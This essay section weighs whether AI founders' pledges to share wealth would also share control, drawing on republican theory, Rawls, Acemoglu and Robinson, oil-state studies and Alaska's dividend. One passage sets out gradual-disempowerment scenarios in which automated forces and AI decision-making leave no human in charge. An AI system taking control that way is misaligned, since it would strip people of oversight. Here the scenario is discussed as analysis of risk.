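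Weeks finds Brockman's spending hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposals for sharing wealth. The company's April paper calls for new taxes and public programs, while Brockman funds a campaign against state safety laws, including some that the paper claims to endorse. Weeks also quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who accuses technology leaders of also pushing for smaller government, which would weaken the state that has to run such programs. Brockman's donations are his own, and an executive can favor higher taxes and oppose a safety law without contradiction. But the donations show that a company can offer to share money while its president pays to limit outside control.

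The premise that money buys influence therefore holds only to a limited extent. Money can get a donor attention and make opposition harder, but it could not make the public like AI.

### What donors keep when they give

Political spending is small compared with the fortunes in AI. If Anthropic's seven co-founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their stock, they will have about $28 billion left, an average of $4 billion each. A donation as large as Andreessen's would take about 0.6% of one founder's remaining fortune. The $79 million that all the AI super PACs spent on Congress is less than 0.3% of the $28 billion. Donors this rich would have to give away nearly everything before political spending became difficult for them.

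Giving money away can also bring influence. The Stanford political scientist Rob Reich (not the former labor secretary Robert Reich) wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that big philanthropy is "an exercise of power", because donors direct private assets toward public purposes they choose. He calls this power unaccountable, donor directed and, by default, perpetual. Voters cannot remove the head of a foundation for spending badly, as they can a health minister.

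American tax law increases this power. Someone who sells stock that cost almost nothing pays up to 23.8% of the gain in federal tax, and Congress decides how to spend that money. Someone who gives the same stock to a charity generally pays no tax on the gain and can often deduct the gift from other income. If Anthropic's co-founders sold stock worth the $112 billion they have pledged, they would owe around $27 billion. If they donate the stock instead, they or the charities they pick will decide how to use that $27 billion too. They might never have sold the stock, though, in which case the government loses less. Democracy Journal's *Democracy and the Donor Class* calls this a form of privatization because it shields money from public control. Reich would replace the deduction with a flat tax credit for all donors, but he thinks the ultrawealthy would have enormous power even without any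 tax advantage.

A donor with tens of billions of dollars can shape a field without giving instructions. If AI fortunes pay for much of the research on AI policy, researchers who need grants may avoid criticizing the donors and choose subjects that interest them. This could happen even if every donor wanted independent advice.

Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, calls the complaint about accountability too formalistic, since public opinion and professional norms restrain federal judges even though nobody elects them either. The comparison helps foundations less than it seems to, because a judge has to publish reasons and can be overruled by a higher court, while a foundation can turn down an applicant without explanation. Reich does not want to abolish foundations. According to Stanford PACS, a university center, in its description of his book, he thinks they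 can serve democracy through "discovery", by paying for long experiments. A foundation could wait 20 years for a result, which few politicians or companies would do.

Reich's objection applies much less to cash. A founder who sends the same amount to every adult gives up the choice of causes but still picks the amount and the country. Under a tax, the founder loses those choices too. Donors therefore keep the least influence under schemes that pay everybody equally and by law, and much more under the AI founders' pledges, which could move the most money soon.

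### Organizing with a secure income

The last premise is that people who are less worried about rent will be more politically active. Weeks points out that people can donate cash to a campaign against those whose taxes paid for the cash. If each of the roughly 270 million American adults gave $1, they would raise more than three times what the AI super PACs spent on Congress.

But they would have to organize, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups find this hard. If a campaign for stricter AI rules succeeds, people who gave nothing benefit as much as those who contributed, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. A handful of companies that stand to lose billions don't have this problem. More income makes a contribution easier to afford but doesn't remove the temptation. This fits the OpenResearch finding that receiving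 $1,000 a month did not make people vote more.

The premise that sharing wealth also shares control is most plausible for people who already belong to an organization, such as a union, because organizations could use the money better than isolated individuals could.

### The kindly master

Critics of wealth-sharing can argue that a powerful company would remain a problem even if it were generous and stayed out of politics. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives the fullest version of this view. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces it to ancient Rome, where having a master made a person unfree, even if the master was kind.

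For Pettit, people are free to the extent that nobody has the capacity to interfere in their affairs "on an arbitrary basis", and he calls the opposite condition domination. Slaves whose master never whips them and lets them do as they like are still dominated, because they live well only with his permission and he could change his mind tomorrow. On the common view that people are free when nobody interferes with them, these slaves would be largely free, and one who learned to avoid the master's anger by flattering him would become freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* also recalls Joseph Priestley's remark that a power able to make the lightly taxed American colonies pay one penny could make them pay "the last penny they have".

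An AI company could be in the same position as the master. It might pay everyone a good income, offer an excellent assistant for free and treat its users fairly for decades. But if people depended on both the income and the assistant, and the company could change the terms whenever it liked, they would have reason to avoid displeasing it. A newspaper, for example, might drop a story critical of the company without being asked.

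Domination can be reduced either by limiting the master's power or by making people less dependent on him. Sharing wealth can make people less dependent, but this depends heavily on where the money comes from. People who live on a company's voluntary payments come to depend on the company instead, which is why some followers of Pettit support an unconditional basic income as a legal right.

Philosophers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On one account, power is not arbitrary if known and effective rules constrain it. A windfall commitment that courts would enforce could then make the payments non-arbitrary, but the company's decisions about its models would remain as arbitrary as before. On the other account, the people affected must control the power, directly or through representatives. A company that wrote its model's rules alone could therefore dominate its users, even if it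 published those rules in detail and followed them faithfully.

Some critics of Pettit reply that the problem he describes is really insecurity, and that there would be little left to object to if everyone could be sure the master would never interfere. Pettit answers that it still matters how people get that security, because someone who relies on a master's good character still has a master. The disagreement matters little in practice for AI companies, since nobody can be sure of the character of executives who have not yet been appointed.

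### Rawls on ownership

The American philosopher John Rawls also thought that generous payments could leave the same people in power. In welfare-state capitalism, the government taxes the well-off and supports people who fall below a decent minimum, but a small class may still own most of the productive assets and so control the economy and much of politics. Rawls preferred either democratic socialism or what he called a property-owning democracy, which National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* describes as a market economy in which the government keeps intervening to spread the ownership of capital widely. People would start out with assets and education, so they would need less help later. According to Catalyst (2018), Rawls thought it "a serious fault" of his book *A Theory of Justice* that he had not sufficiently stressed the difference between property-owning democracy and welfare-state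 capitalism.

On Rawls's view, a monthly check funded by AI taxes is welfare-state capitalism, and so is a windfall commitment that pays for social programs. Altman's American Equity Fund and Amodei's universal capital accounts come closer to a property-owning democracy because people would hold assets. Rawls therefore only partly supports those who say that wealth and control are separate matters. He believed that concentrated ownership produces political power, which is a reason to share wealth, as long as people receive capital and not just income.

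Capital does not always bring control, however. A family with $5,000 in non-voting AI stock would have no say in decisions about AI. National Affairs accepts Rawls's framework but considers his conclusions ill-informed about how the US economy works today. Share classes matter in AI companies, which is at least one reason to be careful in applying his conclusions.

### Companies as private governments

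The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens her lecture *Private Government* by describing the ordinary American workplace as a government that gives nearly everyone a superior to obey, whose orders may be arbitrary and can change at any time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that this passage is headed "Communist Dictatorships in Our Midst". In Anderson's sense, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and it is private when those under it have no say. Maden (2026) quotes her conclusion that most bosses do not merely govern their workers but "dominate them".

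A pay raise does not give workers a say in this kind of government. An engineer at an AI company may be a millionaire and still have no vote on whether to release a model they consider dangerous. But Anderson is writing about workers, and most people affected by AI companies do not work for them. The comparison to workers fits best for people who cannot switch to another model, such as someone whose benefits office uses one to decide claims.

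Defenders of employers say that workers can quit. Anderson answers that this is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. She discusses four protections for people under any government: the freedom to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a voice in decisions. Of these, shared wealth helps most with the freedom to leave. It does much less for someone whose benefits are decided by an AI model, who would need a right to appeal or to human review.

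### One vote among millions

Skeptics can accept that domination is bad and still doubt that a formal share of control would end it. If every American adult had an equal vote in electing an AI company's board, each would hold about one 270-millionth of the vote. Each would have a tiny chance of deciding the result, so most people would have little reason to study the candidates. Someone whose benefits office uses the company's model may feel much the same about being outvoted by 100 million strangers as about being ignored by a chief executive.

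Spreading ownership can strengthen managers. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that when thousands of people each own a few shares, none of them has enough at stake to supervise the executives, who then run the company with little interference. Institutions can vote on behalf of small owners, but they have their own aims. Schneier complains in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that American public pension funds put earning money ahead of directing companies toward the public interest. The millions of teachers and firefighters who own shares through these funds have little say in how the companies are run.

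This is a serious objection to any plan that hands out votes and expects people to feel powerful, but a vote can matter without being decisive. Politicians who can lose office try to guess what voters will tolerate, and the super PACs' retreat from contested races in 2026 shows that rich donors do too. Voters opposed nearly every datacenter that reached the ballot that year, though no single voter stopped one. An executive who cannot lose the job has no need to guess what the public will tolerate.

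People can also have some control without a majority. Pettit and others in his tradition favor contestatory democracy, in which officials must give public reasons for their decisions and anyone can challenge them before an impartial body. At an AI company, this might let someone who lost an account or was refused a benefit demand an explanation and appeal to an outside tribunal. One person could use such a right alone, which makes it more valuable in daily life than a tiny share of the vote in a board election.

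### Two companies

Suppose two AI companies are equally capable and each earns $1 trillion a year. Donor Inc. gives away 99% of its profits under a contract it cannot break, and its founders make every decision. Ballot Inc. keeps all its profits for its stockholders but must obey a board that the country's adults elect.

Donor Inc. pays out $990 billion a year, which is about $2,900 for each person in the United States or, if shared worldwide, about $120 for each person on Earth. That money could help a poor family a great deal. But the founders still decide which model to release, how it responds to questions about an election and which countries may use it. They also keep $10 billion a year, more than 120 times all AI super PAC spending on the 2026 congressional races. If they make a reckless decision about safety, the people who receive the money can stop them only through the law.

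Ballot Inc.'s voters can replace directors who release a dangerous model or let the police misuse it, but they get no money. Someone who loses a job to Ballot Inc.'s AI is no better off for having a vote, and may have to accept degrading work from another employer, which Pettit would also count as domination. The stockholders could become trillionaires and spend part of their fortunes on board elections. People in other countries would use the model, or lose their jobs to it, without having a vote.

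Someone who cannot buy food might reasonably choose Donor Inc. Someone who is financially comfortable but fears a catastrophic release should prefer Ballot Inc., as long as voters and the directors they elect understand the danger. If they don't, a public that wants cheaper and more powerful AI could elect a board that releases models faster than the founders would have.

The example also has to forbid Ballot Inc.'s board from setting prices so low that users get most of the benefit and stockholders get very little. A real board could do this, because whoever controls a company normally controls its money as well. Donor Inc.'s recipients cannot turn their payments into control unless someone will sell them voting shares. Control is therefore the more powerful of the two rights, and the more dangerous one to give to the wrong people.

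A government could hold that control. The older tradition that Pettit draws on distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ending one can make the other worse. If the ruling party also won the elections to Ballot Inc.'s board, the same people would command the police, write the law and decide what the country's most capable AI would refuse to do. They could have it monitor journalists or write propaganda, and use the results to win the next election. A private company that refused such requests would at least be an obstacle. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI above AI companies in his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power.

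Ballot Inc. could reduce this danger by holding board elections at different times from government elections, giving directors long terms and letting courts block any use of the model against political opponents. These protections work only while the courts are independent and the government obeys their rulings. They also make it harder for the public to remove a bad board quickly, and that ability was the main reason for having an elected board.

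## Whether the promises can be relied on

Donor Inc. gives away its profits under a contract it cannot break, but real AI companies can escape their promises more easily. Most of the money would also come only after AGI exists, when the companies expect to be far more powerful than they are now. This creates what economists call a commitment problem, in which people who expect to be weaker later have little reason to trust a promise that the stronger side can then drop.

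### Why elites gave votes instead of promises

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses the commitment problem to explain why, in nineteenth-century Britain and several other countries, a rich minority that controlled the government gave the vote to poorer people. The rich could have kept power and paid the poor to stay calm. Once poorer people could vote, they used the vote to tax the rich. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927.

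Their answer is that the poor would not have believed the payments would last. The rich feared revolution only in some years, and once the danger had passed they would have had no reason to go on paying. With the vote, the poor could set taxes even when revolution was not a threat.

In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution in any given year with probability q, and an elite that keeps power pays only in those years. Suppose that the largest possible transfer is worth $10,000 a year to a poor family, and that the family values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. The vote secures the transfer every year, so it is worth $10,000 / (1 − 0.95), or $200,000. The elite's promise is worth this year's payment plus the payments in later years when the threat returns:

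$10,000 + (0.95 × q × $10,000) / (1 − 0.95) = $10,000 + $190,000q

| Chance of a threat in any year (q) | Value of the elite's promise | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $29,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $105,000 | $200,000 |
| 90% | $181,000 | $200,000 |

If the family expects to gain $100,000 from a revolution, the elite can buy peace with payments only when q is above about 47%, and below that it has to share power. So a poor population that is always well organized may get money instead of votes, because its constant pressure makes the promise of payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and built a welfare state without handing over real political power. In Britain, by contrast, unrest came in bursts.

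The British record fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms soon after the revolutions of 1848 elsewhere in Europe, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Some historians instead emphasize changing values, competition between elite factions for new voters, or middle-class pressure. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably helped, especially in winning the vote for women, but think the poor gained the vote mainly because elites feared revolution.

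The commitment problem is now a standard idea in economics. In awarding the 2024 Nobel prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described it as a reason that harmful institutions often persist.

### How AGI could take away people's leverage

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe how people could lose the means to defend any payment they had won:

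1. AI does most jobs more cheaply than people, so companies stop hiring.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies.
3. Companies and governments no longer earn a return on good wages, schools or safety nets, so they cut them.
4. People can no longer strike or take their skills to a competitor, and a government with advanced surveillance and drones can stop a revolt.
5. The public then gets paid only if the people who control the AI feel like paying.

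In the model above, q falls toward zero. A promise of $10,000 a year is then worth little more than the first payment.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a rise in the corporate share toward the Saudi figure as a sign that the curse had begun. They also expect competition between countries to discourage generous payments, since a state that taxes its AI companies to fund a UBI might fall behind one that does not.

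Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the people who run the state. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or side with a crowd, but automated forces would remove that check. In a milder version of their scenario, people live well on UBI or investments and elections continue, but the government has less and less need to listen to voters. They also consider that companies and governments might hand so many decisions to AI systems that no human is really in charge. In that case, even an honest founder could not keep a promise to share the company's money, because the founder would no longer control it.

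Step 3 is the weakest. Drago and Laine say that governments care about people partly because people bring in money and partly because people can remove them from power, and that in a democracy AI directly threatens only the first. Pensioners in rich countries can't strike, and most have stopped paying tax on wages, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. This is a good reason to doubt that people who lose their economic value will automatically lose their income. But there has never been a democracy in which almost everyone was in a pensioner's position. Today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human police and judges protect their right to vote.

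Voting rights may also become less secure. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take these rights back once it has granted them. Kulveit and colleagues think taking them back would become easier in a state that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their cooperation.

How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. People who notice this might use their remaining influence to change course. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats an AGI that concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

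### What oil did to governments

Some governments already get most of their income from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the research and concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. Autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it.

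The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, and that people who pay little tax question their government less. Ross cites an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports the claim about taxpayers. A taxation treatment made people monitor their officials more, but a windfall treatment did not.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the idea that oil makes states authoritarian. An oil state might be authoritarian for reasons unrelated to oil, so they followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen.

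In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that each side was partly right. There was no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s, but a clear one from about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in the developing world nationalized their oil industries. Until then, a handful of large international companies had kept most of the profits from non-Western oil, so little of the money reached the rulers. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. This is the most convincing account of the disagreement because it explains both the older and the newer data.

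It is also a problem for proposals to have governments collect AI's wealth and distribute it. Oil began to protect autocrats when the state took control of the money. A tax or public stake large enough to fund most of a government would put that government in a similar position, even if the payments were fair at first. The oil studies don't show that leaving the money with AI companies is safer, because they measured whether countries became democratic, not how much power oil companies had.

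The results are much less clear for countries that were already democracies, which matters because the leading AI companies are mostly American. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only those that are poor or have weak institutions. But all seven studies he discusses of local and regional governments, in countries including Brazil and the United States, found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer.

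Rulers with similar oil incomes can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* takes the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who find that Gulf rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's German case, the payments lasted where the pressure on rulers lasted. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt before it began.

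### Norway's head start

Norway is the standard counterexample. It became one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world while selling oil. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, credits what Norway had before the oil, including a stable democracy since 1905, honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Norway also taxes oil companies' profits at about 78%, as the Substack essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out, rather than relying on the companies to share them voluntarily.

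If AGI arrives in a country with strong institutions, Norway is a better guide than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. It still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so the country has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine describe.

### Alaska's missing dividend

Alaska is a closer test of a promised payment, because state law sets how much each resident should get. The formula takes 21% of the Permanent Fund's net income over the previous five years and sets aside half of that for dividends. In May 2016 the legislature approved the resulting transfer of $1.362 billion. The next month Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, leaving $695.65 million, and the legislature did not vote to override him. Residents received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected.

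State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution let the dividend bypass the yearly budget. The state's supreme court ruled against them in August 2017. Justice Winfree wrote in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the constitution forbids earmarking state revenue for a special purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for the income coming out. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. The plaintiffs complained in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that the governor and legislature could now ignore the dividend law. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut had been necessary to ensure future dividends.

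The formula remains law, but the state still does not follow it. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs. Keithley (2026) estimates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid about $3,900. He campaigns against the cuts, but even if his figure is somewhat high, residents got less than half of what the law provides for.

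The fund's principal, by contrast, is intact, because nobody can spend it without amending the constitution. Alaskans had jobs, votes and a popular program dating from 1982, and elected officials still cut their payments when the state needed money. Residents got part of the money back as public services, and they have never gone a year without a dividend. Even so, if a democracy that still needs its workers can cut a payment written into law, a payment that rests on a company's word is much less secure.

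### How easily each promise can be undone

The table puts the AI promises in rough order, with the easiest to undo at the top.

| Form of the promise | Who can undo it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or policy paper | The speaker | Altman's universal basic compute and American Equity Fund; OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and its talks about a 5% stake; Musk's universal high income; Amodei's taxes and capital accounts; Hassabis's idea that public funds buy AI stock |
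| Pledge that the giver can revise | The founders or a board | The Anthropic co-founders' 80%; Anthropic's later additions of 2%; the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment |
| Contract | The parties, if they agree | OpenAI's former profit cap; the Foundation's warrant for more shares; the Windfall Clause, if a company signed it |
| Company charter | Whoever holds the votes needed to change it | The Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors; the Anthropic trust's right to elect most of the board |
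| Statute | The legislature | None so far; Sanders's fund, Amodei's taxes or a UBI, if Congress passed them |
| Irrevocable transfer to an independent holder | Nobody but the holder | Grants already paid; Musk's SpaceX shares, once children own them outright |

Two large blocks of stock don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. Anthropic has already issued the first 5% to its Public Benefit Fund, but the company owns the fund, so the promise is still closer to a pledge than a transfer. The OpenAI Foundation owns its 26% of OpenAI, but the stake doesn't belong in the last row because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

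The order is only approximate, because a good contract can outlast a bad statute. The most important factor is whether someone who would lose from a broken promise can go to court. OpenAI's cap was in writing, but removing it benefited the investors, and the company's chief executive sat on the board of the nonprofit that gave up its claim. Only two attorneys general were in a position to object for the public. Under the Windfall Clause, the organizations due to distribute the money could sue. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet sue for a share of its fund.

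OpenAI has already fallen short on a promise from the top row, to give 20% of its computing power to its own team working on the safety of superintelligence. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, the team got 1% to 2%, on aging hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Those researchers worked inside the company and could complain to its leaders directly, so they had more recourse than a member of the public would have over a promised trillion tokens.

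The constitutional amendment in Altman's 2021 plan would have protected companies and landowners from higher taxes, but only a statute would have protected the payments, as with Alaska's dividend.

All the forms below the top two rows depend on working courts and officials who obey them. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, AGI could weaken both, and a contract or even a statute might then be little more reliable than a speech. That is a strong reason to prefer transfers made now to promises of later ones, and votes or board seats to payments. It is also the best argument for preferring the OpenAI Foundation's present stake to the old cap.

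### The dispute over motive

Critics suspect that some companies never meant their proposals to bind anyone. Salvaggio calls OpenAI's April paper a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy. He compares it with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and would have created a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. The company's paper now recommends audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio allows for a more sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI objected to a single state making these rules, or to the bill's details.

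Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", Fortune reported in April. He thought its ideas would need enormous political effort, which OpenAI was not offering. On this view, a company can look responsible by supporting reforms that will never happen while opposing modest ones that might. He suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind its own agenda.

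*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects to OpenAI's comparison of its ideas with the reforms of the 1930s. American workers won those reforms after decades of strikes in which company guards, police and soldiers killed many of them, whereas OpenAI is offering its ideas in a policy paper. This account of how the reforms were won is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's view of the vote. The essay also notes that OpenAI's paper commits no new capital to the public, only research grants and credits for OpenAI's own products, which it likens to a coupon for the company's store.

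Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be offering stock as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it from all three. This insurance may be less reliable than it looks, though, because governments, like companies, can break their promises. A company that hands over 5% today cannot stop a later Congress from regulating it anyway, or from demanding 50%. In the 1970s, governments that had signed generous contracts with oil companies rewrote the terms or seized the companies' assets.

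Political spending gives these suspicions some support. Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helps fund, spent more than 80 times OpenAI's largest research grant to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports such laws, told Fortune that he hoped the paper meant an end to "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Fortune added that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was reputed to be a force behind the super PAC. Brockman's donations are personal, but outsiders can reasonably wonder whether the paper or his donations better reflect what OpenAI's leaders want.

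Anthropic's spending is more consistent with its proposals. The $40 million it gave to Public First Action supports AI safeguards that would also apply to Anthropic. But stricter rules can hurt smaller competitors more than a company worth over a trillion dollars, so this money does not prove that Anthropic is selfless either. Political donations are also among the hardest payments in the industry to take back. The super PACs have spent their money, while the Anthropic co-founders can still withdraw a $112 billion pledge.

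### What the defenders say

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in this debate but told Fortune that the paper deserved to be taken seriously. She agreed with its claim that governments were behind, since most still treated AI as a technology problem rather than a change in the structure of the economy. Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI, gave OpenAI credit for putting its ideas in writing. She was less impressed by the ideas themselves, because she had heard them all at nine Senate sessions on AI in 2023 and 2024. She thought they lacked a way to be carried out.

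Her account also helps the defenders. If senators heard these ideas years ago and did little about them, the companies are not the only ones to blame for the lack of binding rules. In February 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to plan a national wealth fund, but by December 2026 the administration had not announced one that gave citizens a share in AI. A company cannot pass a tax on itself, so until Congress acts, it may be able to do no more on taxes than propose them.

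Some companies, however, have bound themselves in other ways. OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware let the Foundation's safety committee stop a release. Anthropic created a trust that can elect most of its directors. Amodei has asked for taxes that would cost Anthropic money and for a regulator that could block its models. These steps differ in strength, and officials had to press OpenAI into its commitments, but the steps are hard to dismiss as mere publicity.

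Motive also matters less once a promise is binding. Earl Grey told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and he offered reform to protect the existing order. The 1832 Reform Act still gave the vote to hundreds of thousands of people. A public wealth fund could likewise have value even if Altman's motives were just as self-interested, provided that the fund held the shares and he had no power to take them back.
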